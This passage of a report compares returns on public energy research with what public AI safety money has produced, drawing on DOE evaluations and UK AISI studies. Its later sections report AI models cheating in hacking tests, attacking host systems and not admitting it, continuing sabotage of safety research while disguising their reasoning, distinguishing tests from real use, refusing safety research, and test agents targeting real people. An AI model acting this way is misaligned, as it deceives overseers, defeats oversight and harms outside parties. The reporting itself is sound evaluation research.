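Errors in the energy total have little effect on the ratio. The IEA's 2025 report put members' spending on energy research at just over 0.04% of GDP, and its 2026 report put it at just under 0.05% after a big revision to the European data. A revision of that size changes the ratio by no more than about a quarter. The AI total is much less certain, because it is small and several countries are missing from it.

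Combining all the changes that lower the ratio, except the one to the pound, gives about 115 (43,700 ÷ 384). Combining the two that raise it gives about 1,660 (64,000 ÷ 38.5). The true world ratio is therefore probably between 100 and 1,700. It would be as low as 10 only if governments were spending $5.5 billion a year on AI safety, 50 times the known amount. Some Chinese spending is certainly missing, but there is no evidence that it is on that scale.

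The British ratio could be as low as 7 or as high as 67. The low figure counts five Budget items as AI safety and spreads their total, which Professional Security puts at £455 million, over three years. The items are the AI Security Institute, the biosecurity initiative, the vulnerability centre, the cyber shield and the agentic security unit. The high figure assumes that only 35% of the institute's £66 million pays for research.

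For the United States, the ratio of energy to AI safety spending would be as low as about 110 if NIST's whole $56 million AI budget counted as AI safety spending and the energy estimate were $2 billion too high. It would be as high as about 1,400 if the energy estimate were $2 billion too low and NIST gave CAISI only $7 million of the permitted $10 million. The British and American ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two countries is unlikely to result from how the budgets were measured.

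## What public energy research has returned

The best evidence on what public energy research has achieved comes from the United States, where evaluators have compared the costs of Department of Energy programmes with their benefits. Most found benefits worth at least three times the cost, and some found benefits worth hundreds of times the cost. The reliability of these ratios depends mainly on how the evaluators estimated what would have happened without the programmes.

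### How a retrospective evaluation works

An evaluator adds up a programme's cost and estimates what would have happened without it. The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) compared each new technology with the next best product available at the time. Comparing a new window with those in old houses would have credited the research with savings that other products on the market already offered.

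Next, the evaluator values the savings. For an efficient refrigerator, this is the value of the electricity saved minus any extra cost of the refrigerator. The committee used the wholesale electricity price, because the cost of local power lines doesn't fall when households use less. It left out jobs, because the same money would have created jobs elsewhere. Research whose results have no market price, such as AI safety research, is harder to value this way.

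If a company or another agency also paid for the research, the evaluator has to decide how much of the benefit to credit to public funding. Many evaluators also discount later benefits, counting them as worth less than immediate ones. A dollar that arrives in 30 years is worth 41 cents today at a discount rate of 3% a year, and 13 cents at 7%.

Suppose a government spends $100 million on research into better windows. The windows go on sale ten years later and save households $200 million a year. Without the research, a manufacturer would have launched similar windows five years after that, so the programme produced five years of savings, or $1 billion. Discounted to the start of the programme, those savings are worth $702 million at 3% and $446 million at 7%.

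The manufacturer also had its own researchers working on the windows. The government deserves all the credit for the gain if they would have made no progress in those five years without it, but much less if they would have achieved most of the gain alone. The table shows the benefit for each dollar of public money.

| Share credited to the government | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
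| 100% | 10.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The same programme returns ten times its cost or loses money, depending on the discount rate and the share of the benefits that the evaluator credits to the government. At a 7% discount rate, it breaks even if the government is credited with 22% of the benefits.

The committee found no reliable way to measure the department's share in most cases. Instead, it described what the department had contributed and assumed that a successful programme brought a technology to market five years early. For low-emissivity glass, which has a thin coating that keeps heat indoors, this assumption reduced the National Research Council's estimate of the savings from $37 billion to $8 billion.

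### The National Research Council's study

Congress asked for the study when it approved the department's budget for fiscal year 2000. The committee examined 39 projects and programmes from 1978 to 2000, 17 in energy efficiency and 22 in fossil fuels. The fossil cases covered 73% of the money the department's fossil energy office had received for research and demonstration, but the efficiency cases covered only about 20% of the efficiency budget. According to the National Academies' *Framework for the Study*, the chapter on method, the committee adjusted for inflation but did not discount.

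The table gives costs and economic benefits in billions of 1999 dollars. The efficiency row compares the benefits of the 17 cases with the whole efficiency budget.

| Programme | Cost | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, 1978–2000 | 7.3 | about 30 | 4.1 |
| Fossil energy, 1978–1986 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Fossil energy, 1986–2000 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Total | 17.8 | about 41 | 2.3 |

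International Information Programs' *National Research Council Survey on U.S. Energy Efficiency Programs* (2001), a US government news summary, repeated the press release's more favorable figures of $40 billion in benefits for $13 billion in costs, a ratio of about three. For efficiency, the cost figure seems to include only the $1.6 billion spent on projects the committee reviewed.

Almost all the efficiency benefits came from three projects on building technology. Better refrigerator compressors saved $7 billion, coated glass saved $8 billion, and electronic ballasts, which control the current in fluorescent lamps, saved $15 billion. The department spent less than $12 million on the three together. It spent $231 million on a Stirling engine for cars and $30 million on a Stirling heat pump, both of which the committee classed as failures.

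Efficiency standards and electricity companies' rebates for better models also contributed to those savings. Together with the research, they cut the average American refrigerator's electricity use by more than two-thirds between 1974 and 2001. The committee credited the compressor research only with savings from refrigerators sold up to 1990. It estimated that later standards, and research on replacing refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, saved another $15 billion.

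Fossil energy research did worst after the oil crises, when it was most urgent. Between 1978 and 1981, over 73% of the fossil budget went to making liquid and gas fuels from coal and oil shale. The department moved straight from laboratory experiments to large demonstration plants, which ran over budget and returned little. The fossil programmes after 1986 were more varied and did better. They may have done even better than the table suggests, because the committee's cases included research on gas shales, but it counted only equipment installed up to 2005, when the American shale gas boom was just beginning.

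The committee also estimated environmental benefits of $60 billion to $90 billion, more than the total economic benefits. Much of this came from one programme that reduced nitrogen oxide pollution, and the estimate depends on the value the committee gave to cleaner air.

The National Research Council criticised the department for overstating the benefit of coated windows by ignoring the next best product, and for making unjustified claims about its gas turbine research. A later National Academies review found that the department still calculated benefits by assuming that each technology would fully meet its goals. The committee also listed the 22 most important innovations in efficiency and fossil energy since 1978, and judged that the department had played an influential or dominant part in nine. Companies developed many of the others without the department.

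### Seven later evaluations

Since 2010 the department's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy has paid outside economists to evaluate seven parts of its research. Ruegg and Jordan (2010) describe the method, which extends the committee's approach from single projects to groups of related technologies. *Evaluating Realized Impacts of DOE/EERE R&D Programs* (Ruegg, O'Connor and Loomis, 2014) is a standard guide to the method. The benefits are lower energy costs and better health from cleaner air.

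The table's figures come from Dowd (2025), *Summary of Seven Economic Return-on-Investment Impact Evaluation Studies across Five Offices*. Costs and benefits are in billions of 2024 dollars, before discounting.

| Research evaluated | Period | Cost | Benefit | Ratio, no discounting | Ratio at 3% | Ratio at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, cooling and appliances | 1976–2015 | 0.98 | 293.5 | 299 | 164 | 74 |
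| Geothermal power | 1976–2008 | 0.21 | 57.8 | 275 | 197 | 126 |
| Diesel and other engines | 1986–2008 | 1.36 | 102.6 | 75 | 66 | 53 |
| Wind power | 1976–2017 | 3.81 | 148.1 | 39 | 18 | 6 |
| Home insulation and airtightness | 1994–2015 | 0.49 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Solar panels | 1976–2008 | 5.42 | 27.4 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Batteries for vehicles | 1976–2012 | 1.32 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

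The IEA drew on these evaluations and the 2001 study for its claim that American programmes returned at least three times their cost in most cases. The seven later evaluations support that claim. All seven found at least that return before discounting, six still did at a 3% discount rate, and five did at 7%. The two exceptions at 7% were solar panels and batteries, which returned twice their cost or less. The IEA also names wind and geothermal power as examples that returned several hundred dollars for each dollar spent, but this is wrong for wind, which returned $39.

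The geothermal ratio is doubtful too. The IEA gives geothermal research an internal rate of return of 22%, meaning that costs and benefits would be equal at a discount rate of 22%. If the benefits were 126 times the costs at a 7% discount rate, raising the rate to 22% would have to shrink the ratio 126-fold. But even if all the spending came in 1976 and all the benefits in 2008, the ratio could shrink only about 66-fold (1.22 ÷ 1.07, raised to the power 32). The two figures must therefore rest on different costs or benefits. Most likely, the $210 million covers only the successful geothermal technologies, while the 22% counts the whole programme's budget.

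### What grants to small companies caused

These evaluations all depend on someone's judgement of what companies would have done without the government. Resources for the Future's *Tracking and Evaluation of Research, Development, and Demonstration Programs* describes a more rigorous approach, which uses randomised trials or natural comparison groups to measure a programme's effects. Two economic studies have used this approach to evaluate the Department of Energy's research grants to small businesses.

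*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared companies ranked just above and just below the cut-off for a grant from the US Department of Energy. These companies are similar, so any later gap between them is probably due to the grant. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of getting venture capital and increased its patents and revenue. The effect was stronger for companies that were short of money. Howell concluded that the grants worked by paying for prototypes rather than by signalling quality to investors. The department's larger follow-on grants had much weaker effects.

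In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (2022), Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan looked for benefits beyond the funded companies. They used the fact that some states add their own money to a company's federal grant and others don't, so similar companies receive different amounts. For every patent the funded companies produced, others produced about three more that built on the research, and 60% of those additional patents were in the United States. If all the patents were equally valuable, 30% of the total benefit (1.2 of every 4 patents) would have gone abroad, and an evaluation of national benefits would not count it.

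Neither study gives a ratio of benefits to costs. A patent may be worth nothing, and venture capital is private investment in a company rather than a saving for the public. But the studies show more convincingly than the department's evaluations that public money led to research that would not otherwise have happened.

### Solar panels and the problem of credit

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik calculated how much different factors contributed to the fall in the price of solar panels. They used an equation for the cost of a panel, with terms for factors such as its efficiency, the materials it uses and the size of the factory. Greater efficiency spreads the cost of a panel over more power. A $100 panel costs $1 per watt if it produces 100 watts, but 67 cents per watt if it produces 150.

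Higher efficiency contributed the most to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012, accounting for almost 25% of it. Kavlak and colleagues then linked each change to research, larger factories or learning by doing, which is improvement from repeating the same process. Research was the most important over the whole period, but larger factories became nearly as important after 2001.

The estimates count private as well as public research spending, so they don't show how much of the fall in the cost of solar power is due to governments. Governments also subsidised solar power, which created demand and led companies to build larger factories and do more research of their own. These subsidies do not appear in research budgets.

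The department's solar evaluation covers only one government's research, so it has to divide the credit more finely. At a 7% discount rate, its benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.8 would fall to 1 if the evaluators had given the department nearly twice the credit it deserved. But they counted no benefits after 2008, although installed panels kept producing power and prices kept falling.

The returns on recent research are even harder to assess. The IEA says it is hard to judge what would have happened if its members had spent nothing on solar research since 2015, because China has contributed so much to the fall in costs. Publications and trade carry knowledge across borders quickly, so a country can benefit from research it did not fund.

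### Lithium-ion batteries and the wait for results

Governments were paying for lithium-ion battery research in the 1970s, and the British government funded the first patent in 1981, according to the IEA. Sony sold the first commercial cells in 1991. Electric cars began to sell in large numbers only in the 2010s, after governments had created a market for them.

Battery research would have looked like a poor investment if judged too early. By 2000 the US department had spent $376 million on advanced batteries, including lithium-ion, and the 2001 committee found that the main benefit so far was knowledge. The evaluation completed in 2013 found $3.50 of benefits for every dollar spent on battery research. The IEA now estimates that without public research on batteries and electric cars since the 1990s, the world might use 1.8 million barrels more oil a day, nearly 2% of demand. That estimate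 assumes that companies would not have developed the cars on their own.

### Chosen successes and failed programmes

The seven evaluations are a selected sample because, according to Dowd, the office chose research that appeared to have had measurable successes and for which it had enough data. The evaluated research cost about $14 billion, roughly a quarter of the $59 billion the office received between 1976 and 2017. Dowd still argues that the results are conservative, because the evaluators compared the benefits of a few technologies with the cost of a whole group. Dowd also argues that the benefits would exceed the full $59 billion even if the rest of the research had produced nothing.

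Dowd gives no combined ratio after discounting, but the separate results imply one. The table shows that ratio, then the ratio after adding the cost of all the office's other research, assuming that this research produced no benefits and followed the same timing. The last row also cuts the benefits by the same proportion as the committee's five-year rule cut the savings from coated glass, from $37 billion to $8 billion.

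| Benefit per dollar | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated research only | 47 | 28 | 15 |
| Whole office, other research worth nothing | 11 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Same, with benefits cut as for coated glass | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Selection alone therefore doesn't overturn the result. Even at a 7% discount rate, and assuming the unevaluated three-quarters of the research was worthless, the office's research would have lost money only if the evaluators had given it more than about 3.5 times the credit it deserved. That combination is unlikely, because the evaluators had already allowed for what would have happened without the department, and some of the unevaluated work, such as research on LED lighting, has led to commercial products.

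The evidence is weaker for energy research as a whole. The 2001 committee reviewed most of the fossil budget, including successes and failures, and found benefits of $10.8 billion and costs of $10.5 billion. None of the evaluations covers nuclear power, which once received most of IEA members' energy research money. The department's evaluations also cover only one country, which had the companies and the market to use what its laboratories produced.

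Failed projects don't by themselves mean a programme was bad. The committee thought that a research programme without failures would be too cautious, and that nobody could have predicted which projects would succeed. The Stirling engines might have been a reasonable risk. The coal plants are harder to defend, because the department built them at full scale before testing the technology at a moderate size.

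### Average and marginal returns

A ratio of benefits to costs describes money already spent, but a government deciding on next year's budget needs to know what an extra dollar would do. The IEA nevertheless uses past ratios to forecast future benefits. It assumes that governments will spend $450 billion on energy research over the next decade, as they did over the last one, and that each dollar will return four. From this it calculates what it calls a net return of $180 billion a year over 20 years. That figure is the total spending over both decades, $900 billion, times four and divided by 20, so it still includes the cost of the research. Subtracting that cost leaves $135 billion a year.

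The 2001 committee declined to make this step. It drew no conclusions about programmes then under way and recommended no level of spending.

The average return can be much higher than the marginal return. Suppose benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, as 80,000 Hours assumes, and a programme's total spending has grown from $1 million to $1 billion. Its average return would be about seven times its marginal return, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. The seven evaluations have a combined average return of 15 at a 7% discount rate, which would imply a marginal return of about 2.

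The gap may well be smaller if most of the benefit comes from a few projects that nobody can identify in advance. An extra dollar then buys another chance of finding one, and that chance may be almost as good as the earlier ones, but only while there are plenty of good proposals left to fund. Howell's study comes closest to testing this because it measures the effect of grants on companies near the cut-off, which would gain or lose funding if the budget changed. Early-stage grants clearly helped those companies, so the department could probably have made more of these grants and still had good results. Its follow-on grants had weaker effects, which suggests that the stage of research matters as much as the size of the budget.

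## What public AI safety money has produced

Nobody appears to have calculated a benefit-cost ratio for public AI safety money, though evaluators have done so for American energy research. Governments had spent roughly $430 million on AI safety by the end of November 2026, nearly all of it since 2023. Finding out how anyone used the results is much harder than listing what the money paid for.

Evaluators distinguish outputs from outcomes. An output is something a programme delivers, such as a test report, software or a research paper. An outcome is a change in the world, such as a developer fixing a weakness before a criminal finds it. In energy research, a better refrigerator compressor was an output and lower electricity use was the outcome.

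### What the institutes have delivered

Most of the visible outputs come from Britain. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists about 40 posts between February and late October 2026, though several only announce partnerships. The table gives examples and shows who would have to act on each one to reduce the risk.

| Output | Examples | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the US institute (2024) | The developer |
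| Tests of models anyone can download | Kimi K3, with CAISI (2026) | People who defend computer systems |
| Free testing software | Inspect (2024), ControlArena (2025), Transect and optstop (2026) | Other testers |
| Research papers | Persuasion by chatbots, published in *Science* (2025) | Developers, regulators |

Inspect runs tests on language models, ControlArena is for experiments on controlling them, and Transect helps people follow what an AI agent did during a long task. Optstop saves computing power by ending a test once its estimate is precise enough. All four are free to use, but a list of releases doesn't show how many testers use them, or whether those testers have found dangers they would otherwise have missed.

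Publicly funded AI safety work has come closest to having an effect outside the laboratories in computer security. In July 2026 UK AISI found that the best freely downloadable models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It is roughly how long defenders have before attackers can get the same abilities without a company's safeguards. According to the institute, unusually large jumps by two closed models in April led to international warnings to act. It is not known how many organisations acted on the warnings.

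### Testing whether models sabotage safety research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with research, including safety research. A model that secretly weakened this work could make later models more dangerous. In April 2026 UK AISI published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which reports tests of four Claude models, including versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 that Anthropic had not yet released.

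The testers wrote 297 scenarios in which a model worked as a research agent inside an AI company and had to finish a whole task alone. In some, the research threatened the model's continued operation. A language model then searched the records for sabotage, and people reviewed what it flagged. None of the four models had sabotaged anything, and the few apparent cases were errors by the automated reviewer.

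A second test gave each model a task in which sabotage was already under way. The testers took a record of another model's reasoning and actions, cut it off at various points and presented it as the history of the task. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued a sabotage attempt whose history included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning and its visible work disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The testers don't know why Mythos Preview was so much more likely to disguise what it was doing.

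These tests also provide a possible example of a developer changing its models after an evaluation. UK AISI had tested three older Claude models in November 2025. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for testing models that work as coding assistants in an AI company. In the earlier rounds, models often refused to help with safety research, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. UK AISI calls this an improvement but does not claim that its tests caused it, and Anthropic had its own reasons to want models that do what its researchers ask. To measure the tests' effect, an evaluator would have to estimate what Anthropic would have done without them, the same problem evaluators faced with refrigerators and coated glass.

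### Testing whether models cheat

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July, reports how often models cheated in hacking exercises. In these exercises, a model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers without leaving a defined part of a simulated network. The institute counted as cheating any action that went outside those limits or broke the rules. It treats the rates as minimum estimates because the automated monitor it used to detect cheating may have missed some.

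All the models tried to cheat some of the time, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Test runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. The institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter more.

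Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computer they were running on. In one exercise, which the testers had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. When asked afterwards, models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

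This research has at least improved how AI models are tested. A model that cheats on a test looks more capable than it is, so the institute now reads the test records by hand before publishing a score. Cheating seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent organisation that measures AI abilities.

### A paper from the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project's 60 or so grants are recent, so few have led to papers yet. One of those papers is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which Coefficient Giving also funded. Alignment midtraining adds a stage between a model's general training on text and the training that turns it into an assistant. In that stage, the developer trains the model on many documents describing the principles it should follow, hoping it will apply them in situations where it was shown no examples.

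Baines and colleagues invented a world in which a model chooses crews for trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

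Replacing 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured profit cut that figure to 13%. The charter documents totalled 190 million tokens, the word fragments that models read. In conversation, both versions of the model showed knowledge of the charter and expressed a preference for it over profit at similar rates, so a tester who only asked questions would have missed the change.

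Midtraining also did little for rules that the later training left out. Models followed the two omitted rules 53% of the time in one case and 37% in another, compared with 19% and 26% without the charter documents. Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence doesn't justify confidence that midtraining can solve the main difficulties of aligning powerful systems.

The study used an artificial world, and the researchers warn that AI companies may use the method differently. The result is still useful if it stops a developer from relying on midtraining alone, though an avoided mistake is hard to observe.

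Public money from outside alignment programmes also supports alignment research. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), a paper on how alignment carries over to new situations, acknowledges a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation, along with support from Schmidt Sciences, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, a Quebec research fund and others. No one can tell how much of the paper each funder paid for.

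### Why alignment has no price per watt

The price per watt of a solar panel is a good measure of progress because a watt is the same for every year and manufacturer, and buyers want cheaper watts. Alignment research has no such unit. A cheating rate of 8% depends on which exercises the testers chose and how strict the rules were. If next year's model scores 4% on harder exercises, nobody can tell from the two numbers whether it is better aligned.

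Averages are also less informative when the main worry is a rare disaster. Suppose a model goes through 297 scenarios once each without sabotage. If the scenarios were a random sample of its real work, testers could be 95% confident only that the true rate of sabotage was below about 1% (0.99²⁹⁷ ≈ 0.05). A million research tasks could still include up to 10,000 cases of sabotage. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million runs without sabotage. The scenarios also aren't a random sample, because the testers wrote them.

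Unlike solar panels, AI models may behave differently when they are being tested. UK AISI found that all four Claude models could reliably tell its sabotage scenarios from real use when asked to. This doesn't prove that they noticed during the tests or changed their behaviour, but it means that finding no sabotage is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage research. If the test would expose such a model 90% of the time, finding no sabotage lowers that chance to about 1%. If the model usually recognises the test and is exposed only 10% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 9%. Two institutes could therefore spend the same amount and both report no sabotage, even though one of them learned almost nothing from its tests.

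### Measuring a risk and reducing it

A safety test reduces risk only if it changes what somebody does. Its expected benefit is roughly the chance that it changes a decision, multiplied by the harm the new decision prevents. If a £1 million test has a 1% chance of leading to a fix that prevents £500 million of damage, its expected benefit is £5 million. If the chance is 0.1%, the benefit is £500,000, so the test isn't worth its cost. Nobody has good estimates of the chance or the harm prevented for the tests done so far.

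The institutes lack some of the powers that would help them change decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of AI governance, points out that no law created the British institute. When a company refuses access to a model before release, no one has to tell Parliament or the public. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, argues that without the right tests and comparable results, official mandates produce "the appearance of safety".

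Testing can also cause the kind of harm it is meant to detect. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute runs some tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off to find out what models can do. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AI agents in one such test targeted real people and organisations. The technical report, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two exercises. The actions failed, and the institute knows of no harm. It has since changed its security, examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted one of the attacks, and built a simulation to test other models. GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models.

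### The case for high returns

Even without a measure of outcomes, there is reason to think that extra money could achieve a lot. The Alignment Project had good proposals waiting for funding. OpenAI says its £5.6 million let the fund support more projects that had already been vetted. At the average grant of £450,000, that is about 12 projects. This is direct evidence of what extra money bought, though measured only in projects funded.

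Software and methods cost almost nothing to copy. Each power station needs its own gas turbine, but a tester in Seoul can download Inspect the day it comes out. If every developer adopted one method, its benefits could justify the money spent on many failed grants, as the benefits of a few successful building technologies did for the American energy efficiency budget.

Public money may have attracted private money too. In June 2026 the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of its alignment team joined researchers from another group, Timaeus, to announce a new non-profit, now called Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant equal to about two years of the institute's planned budget. The institute's researchers ran the Alignment Project and gained some of their experience while on government salaries. But several had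 worked at OpenAI or DeepMind or built their reputations elsewhere, and this single case has no comparison group like the one Howell used for energy start-ups.

AI systems may also do part of the alignment research. A paper by the institute's alignment team, summarised by its former member Jacob Pfau, considers a plan to build agents that write code, run experiments and design evaluations. Research would then depend less on scarce experts and more on computing, which governments can buy. Resolution expects theory to help, because a mathematical argument can show which of the many possible experiments are worth running.

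Pfau and his colleagues also write that people need to be able to tell whether an agent has done the research honestly, and that they will notice fewer failures as agents become more capable. In the institute's own tests, the models cheated in roughly 8% to 14% of hacking runs, where a tester can check whether they broke the rules. In alignment research the right answer is often unknown, so a false success could go unnoticed for longer and shape the work that follows.

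### The case for low returns

The move to Resolution can also be read as a sign that money isn't the main constraint. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, while the whole British institute has just over 100 technical staff. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends partly on Resolution's hiring. If the same few experts just change employers, a new budget raises salaries more than it increases research.

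Public researchers also depend on what companies let them see. In the cheating study, the institute could not fully analyse the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it didn't have full access to it. The sabotage tests covered only Anthropic's models. A larger budget wouldn't by itself change either limit.

Research findings may not apply to stronger systems. When the institute announced the Alignment Project's grants, it warned that methods for today's models "may not hold up tomorrow". Irving expects a "phase shift" once models become more intelligent than people, according to Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. *Sequent*, the founding announcement by Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, says that company research programmes are unlikely to provide confidence before anyone trains such a system. They were presenting a rival approach, so they had an interest in saying this, but Baines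 and colleagues found an example of the same problem when a method that worked in a simple version of a task failed after a 2% change in the training data.

Some safety research may also make AI more capable, and so bring the risks closer. According to the AI Security Institute, the Stanford project on predictable training will test whether a technical change speeds up training and improves performance. Developers could adopt the faster training and ignore the safety work. In energy research, by contrast, a cheaper solar panel rarely makes climate change worse. An estimate of the returns on safety funding would have to subtract any added risk from more capable AI, and nobody knows how large that is.

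### Whether climate science is a closer match

Energy research eventually produces things people buy, while climate science produces measurements and forecasts. The testing done by AI safety institutes is much more like climate science. A finding that hackers will have a new ability within months, like a flood forecast, helps only if somebody acts on it. Overland and Sovacool complain that climate research has taught governments much more about the causes of the problem than about how to get people to act. The same complaint could soon apply to AI testing.

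The comparison with energy and climate research also suggests a fairer way to judge AI safety spending. The American committee that reviewed energy research in 2001 counted knowledge as a separate benefit, as it did for battery research. A testing institute's predictions can be checked against what later happens. Judging the institute by the number of disasters it has prevented would be as unreasonable as judging a climate satellite by the tonnes of carbon dioxide it removes.

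Climate records, unlike AI test results, gain value with age, and researchers still use data from satellites that NASA launched around 2000. The British institute tested three Claude models in November 2025, and by April 2026 it was testing four others. Its methods carried over, but the results for the earlier models had already lost much of their value. Testing AI models can also require a company's permission, which climate scientists don't need to measure ocean temperatures.

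Alignment research resembles energy technology research more than climate science, because it aims to produce a method that developers can build into their systems. It is at the stage battery research had reached in the 1970s, when governments were funding work that had not yet led to a product on the market. However, battery researchers had a physical quantity to improve, and nobody has yet found one for alignment.

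## Research budgets or total finance: which comparison is fairer

World climate finance is about 18,000 times the combined budgets of the AI safety institutes, and public energy research spending is about 500 times those budgets. People who argue about whether AI safety is neglected often quote one of these ratios without explaining why they chose it. There are good arguments for using either ratio and for using neither.

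### The case for research budgets

Most climate finance buys equipment that earns its owner money or provides a useful service, such as wind farms that generate electricity for sale and heat pumps that warm homes. Much of this money would have gone into power stations and boilers even if nobody had worried about the climate. Suppose a wind farm costs $100 million and the gas plant it replaces would have cost $60 million. Climate finance includes the whole $100 million, although choosing wind added only $40 million to the construction cost, and less overall after savings on gas.

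Energy buyers can order equipment that generates power without burning coal, but no product on the market makes an AI system reliably pursue what its users intend. The nearest equivalents in AI safety are filters that block dangerous requests and software that monitors AI agents. Research is the only stage that both fields have reached, so only their research budgets are comparable.

The gap in total finance would also remain if AI safety research succeeded. If researchers found a reliable way to align AI systems, every company could copy it cheaply, and the world might still spend far less on it than on one year's solar panels. Because the ratio could stay in the thousands even if AI safety were fully funded, it is a poor guide to how underfunded the field is. This argument is weaker if safe systems need much more computing power or if companies have to hold back profitable models, because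 those costs would be the AI equivalent of building wind farms.

*ITN 201* (Lizka, 2025), a guide to common mistakes with importance, tractability and neglectedness estimates, gives some support to comparing research budgets with each other. Lizka trusts quick estimates most when the problems are fairly narrow and similar in kind, such as malaria and diabetes. Two research budgets fit that description better than a research budget and the cost of rebuilding the world's power system.

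### The case for total finance

The EA Forum's *Neglectedness* entry gives the usual definition, the amount of resources currently allocated to solving a problem, which doesn't single out research. Two diseases might have equal research budgets even though governments already buy a vaccine against the first for every child and the second has no treatment. A comparison of research budgets would wrongly rate the two as equally neglected.

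Money spent on one solution also changes what is left for the others to do. In a comment on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors and Amber Dawn, 2023), John Salter applied this to nuclear war, arguing that work on feeding survivors is worth less if other people's spending makes a war less likely. Similarly, every wind farm that replaces a coal plant leaves fewer emissions for the next climate project to cut.

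Building things also produces knowledge. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt describes the experience curve, in which each doubling in the production of a good tends to cut its cost by a fixed percentage that differs between goods. If the percentage is 20%, ten doublings reduce the cost to about 11% of its original level (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Early buyers of solar panels therefore paid for some of the improvement in later panels, but research budgets don't include that spending.

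Arepo, another commenter under the same post, went further and called energy technology research basically worthless until somebody can deploy the results at scale. That is too strong, because without the early research there would be nothing to deploy. But lithium-ion batteries, for example, saved little oil until governments created a market for electric cars.

Lizka's guide also contains an argument against comparing research budgets. People often compare only part of the spending, such as one country's or one year's, because they can't count everything. This works only if that part makes up a similar share of the total in both fields. Public energy research equals less than 3% of climate finance, while governments pay for somewhere between 8% and 29% of the AI safety spending for which estimates exist. Comparing public research budgets therefore counts a much smaller share of the climate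 effort than of the AI safety effort, which makes AI safety look less neglected than it would if everything were counted.

### Counting Alphabet's expenses as AI safety

People who use total finance tend to count a wind farm as climate spending even if its owner cares only about profit, but count AI safety spending only when the people doing the work call it safety. Arepo criticized this inconsistency in February 2023, arguing that all $203 billion of the 2022 operating expenses of Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be viewed as AI safety spending because the company was "fairly keen not to end the world". Arepo asked by what principle AI was more neglected than global development, and global development more neglected than climate change.

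The researcher Carl Shulman replied that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a technical safety team of about a few handfuls of people, and that the world spent a few hundred million dollars on AI safety. Arepo answered that programmers spend their careers trying to make code do what they want, which is safety in the widest sense. Shulman saw a vast difference between ordinary Google staff and people worried about catastrophe, who did a noticeable share of the world's work on training with human feedback and on attacking models to find their weaknesses. By the end, Arepo claimed only that nobody should assume in advance that ordinary engineers are unconcerned with safety.

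Shulman is right about the count. Most of Alphabet's expenses go on running a search, advertising and video business, which doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. Arepo is right that the two totals follow different rules. Both totals could instead count money by its effect rather than its motive. A wind farm would count because it cuts emissions whatever its owner wants. Most programming would be excluded because it doesn't reduce the risk from AI, though some commercial work on making AI systems dependable probably does. If 1% of Alphabet's expenses did as much for safety as dedicated research, they would add about $2 billion. Including that one company would reduce the ratio of climate finance to AI safety spending from 18,000 to about 940.

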